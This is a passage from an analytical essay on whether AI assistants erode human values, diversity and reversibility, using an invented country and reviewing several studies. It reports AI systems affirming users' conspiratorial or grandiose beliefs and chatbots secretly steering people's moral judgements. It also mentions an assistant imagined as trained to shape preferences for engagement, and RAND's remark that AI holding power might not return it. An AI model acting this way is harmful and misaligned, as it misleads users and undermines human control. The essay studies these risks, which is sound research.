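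It is safer to score the country by both the old standard and the new one. If practical reason had fallen to 45, it would be below both thresholds, and changing the standard could not explain away the loss. At 56 it fails only the old one, so the verdict depends on why the citizens lowered the threshold. If they say that nobody decides alone any more, they are only describing the change they are trying to judge. If they say they found that deciding alone led many people into ruinous debt, they are giving a reason that people in year zero could have weighed for themselves. Researchers could present that reason to adults who have rarely used an assistant. If most of them also accepted the lower threshold, it would be less likely that the assistants had simply taught people to expect less.

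## Judging value change by people's own values

Whoever writes a list of capabilities may care about things that other people don't. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by using each person's own values to judge whether a change harms them, so that nobody has to decide whose values are right. By this standard, an assistant harms a man who values his independence if it leads him to hand over his decisions. The same change may not harm his neighbour, who never cared about deciding alone.

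### What situational disempowerment means

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, turned this idea into something they could look for in conversations with AI. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are inauthentic to her values;
3. her actions are misaligned with her values.

A conversation disempowers her to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. They use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide her in many situations, not passing preferences.

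Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It could pressure her, without her realising, into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might be short of time and let it draft a public comment that misstates her view. All three could equally happen to someone who wanted the development.

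On this definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. People who rely on GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but they still know where they are and can go where they want. In the invented country, losing the ability to tell what one wants from a marriage would be disempowering, but forgetting how to compare mortgage rates would not. The fall in practical reason from 66 to 56 could include both kinds of loss, and the threshold rule would treat them alike.

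The definition also leaves out losses that come from other people's choices. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values deep friendships and works at them, but whose friends live far away or have other priorities. Her life doesn't match her values, but by their definition she is not situationally disempowered. The aunt whose nieces now ask a machine is in the same position, since she understands what has happened and still wants to help. If this happened to every aunt in the country, a survey of situational disempowerment would not detect it.

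### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks, one for each part of the definition. Other software grouped similar conversations and summarised them so that the team could describe patterns without exposing individual users.

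A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they do next, so the team mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A doctor could disempower a patient, for example, because she controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor behaves.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that spies or relatives were conspiring against him, or that he was a prophet. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs at this rate.

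The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. The 8% includes moderate cases, so it cannot be compared with the 0.076%. Users often asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or exactly what to text, and Claude gave them a verdict or a script.

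The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The user had taken on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| The user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| The user had made an inauthentic value judgement | None detected |

Regret was one of the main signs. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted, then came back to say that the words weren't really theirs and that they should have trusted their intuition. But most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them.

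The missing cases in the last row matter most for a claim about changing values. Sharma and colleagues warn that users may feel regret without telling the assistant, or may not realise for years that their judgements have shifted. And someone whose values have changed completely has nothing to regret, so this method works best for people whose values have stayed the same.

The team rated more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude improved, fewer users may have complained about simple failures, which would leave a larger share of personal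 conversations in the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. They also approved more often than average when they had apparently taken on false beliefs, but far less often than average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. People may therefore approve of an influence because they haven't noticed it, although some may want an adviser who tells them what to do.

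These figures are rough estimates of how common the patterns are. The AI rater came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose match on a four-level scale, because a moderate conversation rated as severe still counts as agreement. The team also saw each conversation separately, so it could not see what the advice led to. Users of other assistants may behave differently.

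Two of the four authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in low numbers, and the team used Anthropic's models to do the rating. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already joined Kulveit in arguing that AI could disempower humanity, so the four did not all share the same leanings. The team published its rating instructions, which other companies could apply to their own assistants.

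### Experiments on whether AI changes people's views

Researchers cannot tell from observing conversations whether an assistant changed someone's values or whether she already had them. They can find out through experiments, by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued that people must follow moral rules, and the other that they should do whatever brings the most well-being. Participants judged the dilemmas again right after the discussion and two weeks later. The researchers used their answers to calculate separate scores for rule-based and outcome-based thinking.

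| Score | Gap straight after the chat | Gap two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based thinking | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-based thinking | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The gaps are differences between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With a gap of 0.90, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 82% of the other group.

Every group in this experiment talked to a persuasive chatbot, so there was no control group. But each group's score rose only on the kind of thinking its chatbot promoted, so answering the questions twice probably didn't cause the shift. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had deeply internalised the principles. That may be too strong, since participants were judging dilemmas they had already discussed and may have remembered their conclusions. A second experiment found that the shifts carried over to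 people's views on social and political policies, which is harder to explain by memory.

A smaller experiment tested whether a chatbot could push the same people in both directions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings and four others with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below.

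Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and were 6.8 when they returned. The effect sizes were 0.83 and 1.05. Ratings after the neutral chats did not change significantly. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but pushing some ratings towards the extremes would have been a clearer test.

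Both experiments used chatbots instructed to promote a view, so their effects may be larger than an ordinary assistant's. But people may be influenced even without an argument. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, some of whom used a writing assistant that favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

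*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests how this happens, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort reading and judging the AI's suggestions, which left less for coming up with their own ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the AI's influence.

These studies show that AI can change people's views, but not that the new views are inauthentic. Good teachers change their students' minds too. A participant who had never thought about why rules matter might be glad that a chatbot explained why they do. Researchers could test this by telling participants what the chatbot was trying to do and asking whether they wanted to keep their new opinions.

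### Which values are a person's own?

A woman's values may change when she leaves the army or has her first child. The change can look like a loss by her old values and a gain by her new ones, so the problem of whose values to judge by also arises within a single life.

One answer is that a value is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. The philosopher John Christman develops a view of this kind in *The Politics of Persons*. He holds that a person is autonomous if sustained reflection would not leave her feeling alienated from the way she lives. She doesn't have to be able to give up her deepest commitments or have had other lives to choose from. A devout woman who has never questioned her faith can therefore be autonomous, so the account avoids treating every traditional upbringing as manipulation.

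People judge changes in their values using the values they have now. If an AI assistant has taught a man to value quick decisions over shared ones, he may think about the change only briefly and find nothing wrong with it. The more completely the assistant has changed his values, the more likely he is to approve of the change.

Christman's earlier account is instead about how a desire develops. Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous in relation to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

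Suppose the granddaughter in the invented country learns that her assistant's maker trained it to praise private decisions because people who decide privately ask it more questions. If she is angry, her preference for privacy fails the test. If she doesn't mind, it may pass, unless years with the assistant have left her poor at this kind of reflection. To find out, someone has to judge how well she reflects, which is close to scoring her practical reason. The test therefore relies on an outside standard again, though only for how people think and not for what they conclude.

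The test also requires a lot of self-knowledge. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that accounts like his seem to assume more of it than most people can achieve. Bhat's writers, for example, could not have resisted an influence they didn't notice, and if a researcher had asked them about the process, they would have said they were in charge. They would need to see the evidence before their endorsement meant much.

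Nora Ammann, another of Kulveit's co-authors, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that values are malleable and that AI can increasingly affect how they develop. She judges the legitimacy of a change by how far people determine it themselves. Two people could both come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other not, and we could tell the two cases apart without deciding whether jazz is worth loving.

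Ammann warns that AI might cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones. Critics of AI can easily forget the second risk, which is the familiar objection to fixing values permanently.

Self-determination doesn't always give an answer, because a person's own choices can conflict. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are her own, and the assistant can follow only one.

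### Why every rule for changing preferences has a cost

The usual mathematical model represents what a person wants with a fixed reward function that scores each action. The AI looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person's state of mind, so the same action can score well by her old preferences and badly by her new ones. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by all the preferences she could come to have.

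Their simplest case is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but the first one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Each one scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. If the system shows him three, the totals are:

| Preferences that do the scoring | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
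| Those he has at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Those he ends up with | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the two later gains outweigh the first loss. A rule of following his original preferences would prevent this. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, this rule would keep him one, even if he later had doubts.

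We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. If the system were showing poetry to a reluctant pupil instead, the scores could be the same, and many people would call the result education.

The paper compares eight rules for choosing whose preferences count:

| What the AI should satisfy | Cost |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | It can gain by making her easier to please |
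| Her final preferences | Manipulation passes if she approves afterwards |
| Her initial preferences | It may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The preferences she would have developed without the AI | It cannot help her improve on them |
| Her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Her present preferences, looking only one step ahead | It is less capable, and may still serve clickbait |
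| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All the preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below having no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Initial preferences can be a poor guide even when they harm nobody else. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, but hates it once he becomes one. An AI that followed his initial preference would keep encouraging him to live a life he no longer wants.

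Carroll and colleagues show by example that each rule can go wrong. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they don't prove that no better rule exists. They also point out that people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

The rule about final preferences matters in practice because the paper likens it to the common method of training chatbots on people's approval of finished answers. Sharma and colleagues found high approval for risky conversations, so it is reasonable to worry about this training. But they also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, selecting the answers that the model scored highest changed the share of disempowering answers little.

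### Applying the standard to the AI assistants

Suppose researchers in the invented country interview 1,000 adults in year zero and again in year fifteen. In the first interview, they ask everyone whether they would object if using an AI assistant led them to stop believing that people should talk over a serious decision with those it affects. By year fifteen, 300 of them have stopped believing this. The researchers show these 300 their old answers, explain how the assistants usually presented such decisions, and ask whether they are glad of the change.

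| | Glad of it in year fifteen | Sorry about it in year fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Would have accepted it in year zero | 80 | 10 |
| Would have objected in year zero | 120 | 90 |

Of the 300 changes, 210 (70%) were for the worse judged by people's original values, and 100 (33%) were for the worse judged by their present values. A critic of AI could quote the first figure and an assistant's maker the second, using the same interviews.

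The loss is hardest to dispute for the 90 people who object to the change by both sets of values. They have lost something by their own values, and we can say so without a list of capabilities. For similar reasons, it would be hard to call the change a loss for the 80 who accept it by both sets.

The other 130 disagree with their earlier selves. Researchers could look at how their views changed, including whether the assistant gave reasons or just never suggested asking anyone else, and whether they could easily have gone elsewhere for advice. A man's present view deserves more weight if he changed his mind after hearing good arguments on both sides, but his earlier view deserves more if his assistant left out one side to keep him using it. Many cases will fall somewhere between these.

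The 90 are only 9% of the adults interviewed. Anyone who says the country as a whole has declined has to decide how many such losses make a decline and whether other people's gains can make up for them. They can't decide that from people's own values, because those values conflict.

The interviews also leave out everyone who was a child in year zero. The granddaughter never held the old belief, so she has no earlier self who could object to losing it. Carroll and colleagues suggest their model could be adapted to the combined preferences of a group. But a society's values can change completely without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger ones grow up with different values. If the researchers came back after a hundred years, they would find nobody who had given up the old belief, whether the country had improved or declined.

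## Measuring loss of diversity

Researchers can catch changes that arrive with a new generation by comparing the whole population's answers at two dates to see whether opinions have become more alike. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, treat falling diversity as an early sign that one set of beliefs is becoming dominant and hard to dislodge. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that if many people rely on AI models that give similar answers, their society may have fewer ideas to draw on.

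Measuring loss of diversity is appealing because people can count opinions without agreeing on which ones are right. A priest and an atheist could both accept that their country once had four common views about family duty and now mostly has one.

### The effective number

Suppose researchers in the invented country ask adults whether a daughter may take a good job abroad when her father is too frail to live alone.

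| Answer | Year zero | Year fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| She may go | 25% | 70% |
| She must stay unless someone else can look after him | 25% | 10% |
| She must stay unless he releases her | 25% | 10% |
| She must stay in any case | 25% | 10% |

People give four answers at both dates, so a simple count shows no change. The effective number also reflects how common each answer is. It is the number of equally common answers that would be as diverse as the ones people actually gave. If *p* is the share of people who give an answer, there are two usual ways to calculate it:

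Exponential of Shannon entropy: exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Inverse Simpson: 1 / Σ *p*²

Both formulas give 4 in year zero. In year fifteen, the Shannon version gives about 2.6 and the Simpson version about 1.9. The Simpson version is easier to picture, because Σ *p*² is the chance that two random people agree, which rises from 25% to 52%. Squaring the shares gives small groups little weight, so someone who worries about rare views dying out should prefer the Shannon version.

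Both results depend on which answers the researchers treat as different. The next table uses the Shannon version on the same survey.

| How researchers count the answers | Year zero | Year fifteen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate answers | 4.00 | 2.56 | −36% |
| The three "must stay" answers merged | 1.75 | 1.84 | +5% |
| "She may go" split into two equal groups by reason | 4.76 | 4.16 | −13% |

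Merging the "must stay" answers makes measured diversity rise instead of fall, because the country goes from a 75–25 split to a slightly more even 30–70 split. Someone who thinks it only matters whether the daughter has a duty to stay would merge them, while someone who cares about the reasons for that duty would keep them apart. Researchers should therefore choose their categories before they see the results, but that choice still depends on a view about which moral differences matter.

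The same thing happens with real data. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 responses from 15 AI models asked for metaphors about time. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 when they counted every metaphor in every response, but 1.86 when they counted only the 617 responses that settled on one. They also warn that a number near two can result from two equally popular ideas or from one dominant idea and many rare ones, so readers also need to see each idea's share.

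Sorting answers into simple categories also loses information about how close they are to each other. "She must stay unless he releases her" is closer to "she must stay in any case" than to "she may go", but in the formulas all three are equally different. Qiu and colleagues instead arrange concepts in a tree and measure how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are. Many others use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then compare the lists to calculate a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts and typically near 0 for unrelated ones.

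### Variety within one person and across people

Suppose four people each used to consider only one answer to the question about the daughter, and each believed a different one. After consulting AI assistants, they all consider all four answers and conclude that she may go. Diversity has risen from one answer to four if researchers count what each person considers, but fallen from four to one if they count what the group believes.

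Individual stories can mix more genres while writers as a group rely more on the same few. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people wrote stories with different amounts of help from AI. Stories written without AI combined 3.45 genres on average, compared with 4.07 when AI did most of the creative work. But as AI did more, the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

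### Experiments with writers

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4, now an old model, for one story idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which mostly meant how publishable a story was.

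Access to AI ideas helped each writer but made the stories more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. The scores of stories written without AI covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

Later reviews suggest that this result does not hold everywhere. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pooled the results of many experiments, concludes that people who work with AI produce more similar work "in some settings". *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested only a few fixed set-ups. These tests show that AI can reduce diversity, but not how much it will as people and tools change.

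*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compares Indian and American writing. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking for leave. About half of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it.

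Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse. Indians who used AI also repeated words less within each essay, bringing repetition to about the American level. Their individual essays therefore became more varied in vocabulary while the two groups' writing became more alike.

It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people liked. No Indian who wrote without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, but sushi appeared in three essays by Indians who had AI suggestions. The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the groups were small. Someone may also accept "sushi" to finish a short paid task and still prefer biryani.

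### Do different AI models give the same answers?

If AI models differed enough, people could keep some variety by using different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models sometimes produced identical sentences.

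Random pairs of responses scored much lower, between 0.1 and 0.2, at least partly because most of them answer different requests. Two essays about cats will be more alike than an essay about cats and one about taxes. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8. So some of the convergence remains, but a good part of the original gap came from the choice of baseline.

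Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. About 80% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may have copied a human habit. The team tried to gather human answers online, but they suspected that AI had written most of what they received. Anyone who wants to know how varied human writing was before AI may soon have to rely on old records, much as fisheries scientists do.

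Rewording a request also made the responses less similar. When the models were told to write as a poet known for startling images, their responses were much more varied according to the similarity-based measures. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could have been chance. Much of the added variety may therefore have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

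### Evidence from chats, science and national surveys

Qiu and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity in what people write to AI. They picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their analyses pointed to a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

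They call this evidence preliminary, and other changes over the year could explain part of it. The messages also show what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believe. A user who stops asking about abortion may not have changed her mind about it.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Samples of papers that used AI methods covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples that did not. The most likely reason is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who did not, which gave them good reason to work in those areas.

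The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a fall over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, science as a whole could have covered as much ground as before. Later papers that cited an AI paper also covered 3.46% more ground on average than those that cited a non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

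Surveys of what people value, by contrast, show countries mostly growing apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 values, although the pace slowed in later years. For example, the share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% in an early survey to 18% in the latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

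Countries in the same region became more alike, while the world as a whole became more divided. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others. These surveys ended before most people had used a chatbot, so they can't show what AI does to values. They do show that values did not converge worldwide during four decades of growing contact between countries, and that anyone who claims diversity is falling has to specify whether they mean in families, in countries or across the world.

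### When convergence is progress

If half the adults in a country once accepted slavery and only 1% do now, the effective number of positions on slavery has fallen from 2 to about 1.06. Hardly anyone would call this change a decline or want to restore the earlier diversity.

If 99% of adults came to accept slavery instead, the effective number would also be about 1.06. Qiu and colleagues give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs on which a population might converge. Because the formulas use only the sizes of the groups, people with different values can agree on the measurement, but it can't show whether a change was for the better. Treating every fall in the number as a loss requires the further standard that more variety is better, and the case of slavery shows that this standard is wrong as a general rule.

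Growing diversity is no more reliable as a sign of progress. Jackson and Medvedev found that differences between countries over whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%, as acceptance rose much faster in Western countries than elsewhere. Someone who favours acceptance would prefer every country to have become more accepting, which could have left the world less diverse. Someone who opposes acceptance would prefer countries to agree that homosexuality is not justifiable, so neither person has reason to welcome the growing difference itself.

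Convergence can also result from learning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar openings. The loss of variety was part of getting better if players abandoned openings that lose, but they may have missed better openings if they all copied a fashionable one and stopped trying others.

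### What Mill's argument adds

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave reasons for valuing disagreement. An unpopular opinion may be true, in which case people who never hear it stay mistaken. It may be partly true and supply something the majority has overlooked. Even if it is false, people who have to answer it understand better why they believe what they do.

Mill expected people to agree on more and more questions as they learned, and he considered this both inevitable and necessary. He worried that they would then repeat the right answers without knowing the reasons for them, so he wanted teachers to find some substitute for real opponents.

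His argument gives a reason to regret a fall in diversity only where people could be mistaken and might learn from each other. It has little bearing on whether parents call a baby Clara. Even those who doubt that moral facts exist can apply it to moral questions, because people can be wrong about consequences, such as how frail fathers fare when their daughters leave.

How people came to agree matters too, because agreement that comes from a single assistant is weak evidence. Qiu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such agreement can go wrong. In it, an AI learns from its users' opinions and reports a combined view back to them. Each user treats this view as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. She becomes more confident, and the AI learns from her new confidence, so the same evidence counts again.

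Write *N* − 1 for the number of users, λ₁ for how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ for how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. In the model, the group fails to reach the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both levels of trust to be above 0.1. Real people also talk to each other and check facts, which may break the loop. The model concerns a quantity with a correct value, so it applies more directly to beliefs about how competent carers are than to beliefs about how much a daughter owes her father.

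The fall from 4 to 2.6 in the invented country therefore does not by itself show a loss. Researchers could ask each adult for the best reason for an answer they reject, and ask people who hold that answer to judge whether the reason is fair. Suppose 60% of adults could do this in year zero and only 35% can in year fifteen. Mill would call that a loss even if it is true that the daughter may go, because people understand the question less well. If the share stayed at 60%, and people had changed their minds after seeing that fathers did well with paid carers, the same fall could be progress.

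People also have to encounter the remaining disagreement. If the 30% who think the daughter must stay all lived in a few remote districts, the effective number for the country would still be 2.6, but most adults would rarely hear anyone object to her leaving.

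## Measuring whether a change can be undone

People who disagree about whether a daughter may leave her frail father can still agree that it would be a mistake to settle the question permanently. Any of them might be wrong, and anyone unsure which values are right has a reason to preserve the option of changing them. Irreversibility, like falling diversity, is therefore a possible warning sign that people can look for without first agreeing on a standard.

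### The value of waiting

Economists have argued that it can be right to delay a permanent step, even one that looks worthwhile on average, if its results are uncertain and people expect to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* about wild land that developers could build on but nobody could restore. Claude Henry made a similar argument about investment in the same year. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, or loosely option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

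Suppose the government of the invented country wants to close its public advice centres permanently and leave the work to AI assistants. This has a 60% chance of going well, which would be worth +60, and a 40% chance of going badly, which would be worth −80. A one-year trial would show which outcome to expect, but the trial itself would be worth −5.

Close now: 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 80 = +4

Wait for the trial: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = +31

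Waiting is worth 27 more because the government can drop the plan if the trial goes badly. If it could reopen the centres cheaply, it would have less reason to wait. Closing them now and reopening them after bad news would be worth 36 minus 40% of the reopening cost, leaving aside any harm in the meantime. That is better than waiting if reopening costs less than 12.5. Being able to undo a change cheaply is therefore also useful to people who want to adopt AI quickly.

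*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

### Where values enter the calculation

The government can compare 31 with 4 without a theory of the good life, but someone had to choose the figures of 60 and 80, and someone will have to judge the trial. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

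| Assumption | Close now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +4 | +31 |
| The bad outcome is worth −10, not −80 | +32 | +31 |
| The closure is certain to go well | +60 | +55 |
| Those who judge the trial are right 80% of the time | +4 | +17.4 |
| They approve the closure whatever happens | +4 | −1 |

The argument gives a reason to wait only to people who have some doubt that they are right and who think a mistake would be serious.

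The last row matters most for changes in values. If people come to rely on the assistants during the trial year, they may call the trial a success regardless of how it affected them, and the government would then have paid for a trial that could not change its decision.

### What people would need in order to go back

Whether a country could undo a change depends on several things that researchers can check separately.

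| What going back requires | How to check |
|---|---|
| Skills | Take the AI away and measure how well people do the task |
| Institutions | Count the offices, training courses and experienced staff that could take over the work |
| Legal powers | Find out who can order a return and who can block it |
| An affordable switch | Estimate the money, time and disruption involved |
| The wish to go back | Ask people, both before and after they have tried living without the AI |

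In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if people began to lose it faster. To keep that ability, an organisation would have to maintain its staff's expertise, its knowledge of how it works and its ways of deliberating. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux said people might fail to take control back because AI systems that held power might not return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing systems from so many decisions at once might be very costly.

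An average of the five checks would be misleading, because undoing a change requires passing all of them. A parliament may have the legal power to bring back human advisers and still be unable to do it if nobody has trained any for ten years.

In 2018, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues published a case study of an IT service firm that stopped using software which had automated part of its accounting, and inadvertently discovered that its accountants had lost skills. They had relied on the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). This made it hard for the firm to go back to working without the software, and the accounting manager had little wish to do so. He still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports. *The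 Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same team of researchers, argues that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge such a loss.

### Can doctors still find growths without AI?

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors worked without the software after getting used to it.

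Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021, after which it was active on some days and off on others. The team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

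The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the team had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients before and after probably still differed in ways the team could not adjust for.

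Another reason for doubt is that detection with the software switched on was 25.3% in the later period, no better than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they began using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection in the later period, both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

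Another objection is less convincing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two secondary measures that did not fall significantly. One of them, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% was almost proportionally the same as the drop in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could not have ruled out a rise or fall of nearly half.

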